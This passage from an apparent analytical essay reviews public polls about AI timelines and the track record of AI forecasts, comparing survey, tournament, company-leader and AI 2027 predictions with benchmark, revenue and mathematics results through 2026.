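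| Expected time from 2024 | AI that does all jobs as well as people | Superintelligent machines beyond human control |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| 6–10 years | 8.3% | 6.4% |
| 11–15 years | 6.7% | 7.6% |
| 16–20 years | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| More than 20 years | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Never | 71.6% | 66.1% |

The median Swede thinks AI will never do all jobs and superintelligence will never arrive. Among the 28% who do expect AI to do all jobs, the median falls near the start of the 11–15 year period, or around 2035. The corresponding median for superintelligence is near the end of that period, around 2039. A newspaper could accurately report either that most Swedes think AI will never match people at every job, or that Swedes who expect this think it will take about eleven years.

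The yes-or-no question probably exaggerates the skepticism. A person who thinks AI has a 40% chance of doing every job by 2050 may well answer "will not" when the only other choice is "will". The table then counts that person as certain it will never happen. Fors Connolly and colleagues also note that they asked about jobs, and that AI researchers give much later dates for occupations than for tasks.

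More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected AI to do every job (28%), even though a machine that is literally superintelligent should be able to do most jobs. The wording may explain this. "All types of jobs" may make people think of physical work, while "superintelligent machines" may remind them of films in which the machines don't do ordinary work.

Leaving out "never" as an option also distorts the answers. In Dreksler's survey, people asked for the year by which AI with subjective experience would be 90% likely could not answer that there was no such year. Yet the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that such AI would never exist. Anyone who believes that can't give it more than a 75% chance by any year, so some of the answers behind the public's median 90% date of 2075 must have come from people who had no way to give their real answer.

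Among the Swedes who expected superintelligence, those who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly gave slightly later dates for its arrival (a correlation of 0.14). Education made no significant difference.

### How examples can change an answer

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the largest known effect of this kind. When asked to estimate the risk that AI will destroy humanity, college graduates who saw the odds of various rare events with the question gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who didn't. A factor of a million is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

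This experiment was about the size of a risk, and estimates of dates probably can't move as much. An estimated risk of 5% can shrink tenfold repeatedly without reaching zero. Most guesses of when human-level AI will arrive fall between one year and a few hundred years from now, so they differ by a factor of a few hundred at most.

The reason for the effect may still apply here. Few people have experience with one-in-a-million risks, and few know how long new technologies usually take, so they may rely on whatever numbers come to mind. Someone who has just read that factories took decades to benefit from electricity may answer in decades, while someone thinking about how much chatbots improved last year may answer in years. A shift of only a factor of five would turn a guess of five years into 25, about how long Dreksler's respondents thought it would take to reach a 50% chance.

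Giving every respondent examples would not necessarily make the answers more accurate, because the answers would depend on which examples the pollster chose. Nuclear fusion would push the predicted dates later, and AI's recent results in mathematics would push them earlier. A pollster could show each set of examples to half the sample and use the difference between the halves' answers to measure how firmly people hold their views.

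### "Too fast" is not a date

Most polls about AI's progress ask whether AI is moving too fast, not when anything will happen. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September, in which 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

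A forecaster can't turn the 64% into a date, because respondents were comparing AI's pace with the pace they would like. One person may say "too fast" because they expect AI to replace human AI researchers next year and fear what follows. Another may say it because they dislike data centers and chatbots in schools, even though they expect nothing dramatic this century. A third, who expects superintelligence in 2027 and looks forward to it, might say the pace is about right.

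Politics also affects the answers. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too quickly", a gap of 22 percentage points. In a YouGov (2026) poll about four months earlier, the figures were 71% and 66%, a gap of five points. The polls used different samples and wording, but it seems unlikely that the parties came to expect very different dates over one summer. A simpler explanation is that AI had become an issue in the midterm elections.

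It is even hard to tell whether opinion changed between February and September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view in February, almost the same as the 64% in September's AP-NORC poll. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. If we count only the Pew respondents who chose a speed, 75% said "too quickly" in February, and the share had fallen by about ten points by September.

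The 2023 AIMS survey is easier to compare with Pew's because 19% of its respondents were uncertain. In the AIMS survey, 49% said AI development was too fast, so worry about the pace probably grew between 2023 and early 2026. That doesn't show whether people expected human-level AI sooner.

These polls are more useful for judging whether governments will slow AI development, which most expert forecasts assume won't happen. In 2023, 71% of AIMS respondents supported government regulation to slow AI development. When the question instead asked whether they opposed such regulation, 37% said they did, so some people apparently agreed with both versions. Most Americans would probably accept a slowdown, but a forecaster would still have to judge whether and when politicians will impose one.

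## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. In earlier decades, I. J. Good and others made the opposite mistake and expected human-level AI by dates that passed without it. The recent forecasts were mostly about test scores and revenue a year or two ahead, while the older ones were about human-level AI, so it isn't obvious which record is the better guide to when an acceleration will begin.

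### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from 1950 onward. They reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. The predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years, but about a third of the predictors expected AI 16 to 25 years after they made their prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

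A cynical explanation for predicting AI in twenty years is that the date is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too far off for anyone to check during the researcher's career. Another is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala tested the second explanation on 55 predictions and found that only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

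They also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this finding came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that they had apparently misread a column labeled "expert authority". It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert intuition instead of a model or an argument, so the same person could be in both groups, as Good was. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

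| Predictor | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

In the sparse data available, AGI researchers expected AI sooner than other groups did. This may be because they knew more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

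Neither version shows whether people were too optimistic in general. In 2012, a predicted date for human-level AI could only have been shown to be too early, because nobody can tell that a date is too late until human-level AI arrives.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Questions about a fixed date avoid this problem. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, asked 421 people between late November 2024 and January 2025 what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results, in a review written with the groups that ran the survey:

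| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
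| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualized | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. OpenAI announced o3 during the survey, however, and the model raised the FrontierMath record to 24%, which gave later respondents a better starting point. Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated them on OSWorld and Cybench.

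Respondents were furthest off on revenue, which they underestimated despite being unusually optimistic about AI. The starting figure they were given, $4.7 billion, was out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from $6.4 billion would give only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew nearly fivefold.

The forecasters overestimated public concern, however. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

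### Why forecasts for 2026 were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but they had already reached $100 billion by July.

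FrontierMath scores exceeded the forecasts by even more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a Forecasting Research Institute study in which the experts' median forecasts were 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Todd, a member of the institute's LEAP panel, predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026.

Todd gives two reasons for such errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that equal steps of progress don't add equal numbers of percentage points. A better measure is the odds of a correct answer, $p/(1-p)$. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 10% to 20%, but going from 10% to 12% raises them by less than a quarter.

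On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% to about 41% between the start of the survey and the end of 2025, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 34. If the odds had kept growing at that rate for nine more months, the score would have reached about 90%, close to the actual 94%. Extending the rise in percentage points instead would have given only about 70%. But the forecast also depends on which past period we extend. If we start from o3's 24% instead of 2%, the odds method gives just 55%.

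Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. That was a fairly easy prediction, because it only required the economy to stay roughly as it was. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Superforecasters were also too cautious about AI in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by September 2025. Four of those 38 were about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each.

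| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four outcomes depended on better language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' forecasts and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'.

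Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, but the superforecasters' caution brought them closer to the actual results. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The same caution about how quickly new technology would arrive made their AI forecasts less accurate.

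Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

### Mathematics: 2054 or 2026?

In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers again for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, some thirty years after the survey. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

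A median of thirty years still leaves some chance of an early solution. If that chance is the same every year, it is about 2.3% a year, or 4% over 21 months. The researchers answered questions about dozens of tasks, so one or two surprises of that size wouldn't be unusual. But other groups were also surprised. Todd gave a Millennium Prize solution a 7% chance by December 2027.

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked LEAP's panelists an easier question, whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put it at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. If the chance is the same every year until AI succeeds, 60% by 2040 means about a 6% chance in the first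 year.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter, requiring that AI solve the problem by itself and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. The median forecast, from just 17 forecasters, was December 2035. Because of the publication requirement, the question can stay open long after AI has solved the problem.

The AI Impacts respondents may likewise have assumed that AI would have to work without any human help, or that mathematicians would need years to accept its proof, but these assumptions would explain little of their 28-year error. AI Impacts also asked only when the task would be feasible, so the correct answer was a date slightly before the actual solution.

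In the 2023 survey, respondents expected AI to solve a famous open problem three years after it could do every task. They probably assumed that such a problem needs a kind of insight that AI would acquire last. Armstrong and Sotala had distinguished between "grind", which people can predict from the amount of work involved, and "insight", which they usually can't. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, and they took its age as a sign that a solution was probably not close. Todd made a similar assumption, expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

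AI still solves a smaller share of open problems than of problems with known answers, but it is solving open ones much sooner than he expected. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes models that solve about 90% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, whose answers are already known. By the autumn of 2026, AI had solved 10 of the 49 problems in a separate FrontierMath collection of open questions, five alone and five with human mathematicians. One of the ten was among the three problems in the collection classed as breakthroughs.

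For someone predicting when an acceleration will begin, the mathematics forecast is mainly evidence that researchers misjudged the order in which AI would acquire abilities. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem before it could do every task, so it might also master AI research long before it can do every job. The error doesn't show how far off high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is.

Researchers' forecasts haven't always been too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey's 32 milestones about six years later and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. Some forecasts about mathematics have also been too early. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. His forecast was nine months too early, while the typical researcher's was 28 years too late.

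### How closely events have followed AI 2027

The AI Futures Project scores its *AI 2027* scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that real events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At a fraction $r$ of the scenario's pace, an event $m$ months into the scenario should happen after $m/r$ months. The scenario was published in April 2025 and has AI's rapid self-improvement beginning 21 months later, in January 2027. At 65% of the pace, the 21 months become about 32, which moves the start to December 2027.

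By August, Lifland and colleagues had raised the estimate to 70–90%, which puts the same event between March and October 2027. Part of the increase may come from dropping some older predictions, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025. One of the dropped predictions was that the SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85%, but the best score was 74.5%.

The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February, the mean pace was 75% and the median 84% if every prediction counted equally. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. They were grading their own work, but they published the individual results, so others can weight them differently.

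The scenario underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. It also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the real lead to be two months at most. In the scenario, China brings its AI companies together into one national effort in mid-2026, which hasn't happened.

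The measure closest to an acceleration, AI's effect on the speed of AI research, changed most. In August it was far behind the scenario's other measures, but METR's report on Anthropic put it five months ahead of the scenario in November. Either AI's effect grew very quickly over the summer, or one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario used its writers' most likely dates, and their median dates were later, so progress a little slower than the scenario doesn't mean that they were too optimistic.

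### Company leaders

Leaders of AI companies have a reason to make progress sound fast, but Todd found that their predictions were only slightly too early. Their predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate if read as predictions for the next six to 18 months.

*2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection on LessWrong, gives a less favorable picture. In early 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which the collection marks as false for September 2025. Elon Musk's 2024 prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 also failed. In 2025, Musk predicted that digital superintelligence would arrive that year or "next year for sure". The deadline for that prediction is the end of 2026, less than a month away.

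Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, came much closer when he predicted in July 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably appear within a year. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution followed about 14 months after his forecast, which the AI critic Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy". OpenAI was too cautious in expecting AI to make only "very small" discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028.

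The collection's results differ from Todd's partly because the two use different standards. A prediction that something will happen in six months counts as wrong in the collection if it takes twelve, but it still fits Todd's rule. The collection also consists of striking near-term predictions, which tend to come from people who expect a lot from AI.

Todd's rule is harder to use for longer forecasts. In 2025 Amodei thought that AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks was likely within two to three years. The rule implies multiplying leaders' timelines by one to three, which would make that two to nine years. The essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), which predicted AGI by 2027, can't be fully graded yet either. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, four as undecided, and one, that open-source models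 would fade, as clearly wrong.

### How far to move a date

Even if forecasts of AI have been too slow so far, that may not justify moving every date earlier, because a forecast of when something will happen can be scored early only if the event comes early. We already know that the 2054 date for mathematics was too late, but if progress had been slower than researchers expected, we might not have found out for decades.

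Forecasts for a fixed date are fairer evidence, and they also tended to predict slower progress than occurred, but by a smaller margin. Of the five benchmarks in the survey for 2025, AI clearly beat the median forecast on two, matched it on two and fell short on one. The larger forecast errors came in 2026.

Those misses all come from one period of fast progress. If AI had returned to its slower trend in 2025, Todd's halfway forecasts would have been too fast instead. Someone who now moves every forecast date earlier is mostly assuming that the faster trend will continue.

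Test scores can also rise without the change that forecasters care about. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in February 2026 that superforecasters were the "most bullish group" on AI forecasting. They expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on a test called ForecastBench by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that many superforecasters expected an early result because of how the test works.

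To pass the test, AI has to beat a fixed human score from 2024 on questions that often involve weather, sports or financial data, and new AI systems get another chance every two weeks. Several superforecasters therefore expected AI to pass without becoming better than they are at judging world events. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the institute raised the same doubts in its full report, though only briefly in its blog post.

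Forecasts of faster AI research are more relevant to an acceleration, but there are very few to score. METR's estimate for Anthropic was far above what Greenblatt and the AI Futures Model had considered likely for 2026. If METR is right, forecasters expected both faster AI research and higher test scores to come later than they did. That is a good reason to expect faster AI research sooner. Forecasts of little economic change were correct, so they give no similar reason to expect an economic acceleration sooner.

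We can't use forecasters' track records to decide whose long-range dates to trust either. In the 2022 tournament, people who made accurate short-range forecasts did not share a particular view about long-term risks. In the survey for 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's scores but infer from them dates for HLMI that are decades apart.

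Forecasters could improve by giving wider ranges. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, asked people to answer questions about AI with ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so different that no outcome could have fallen within more than half of them.
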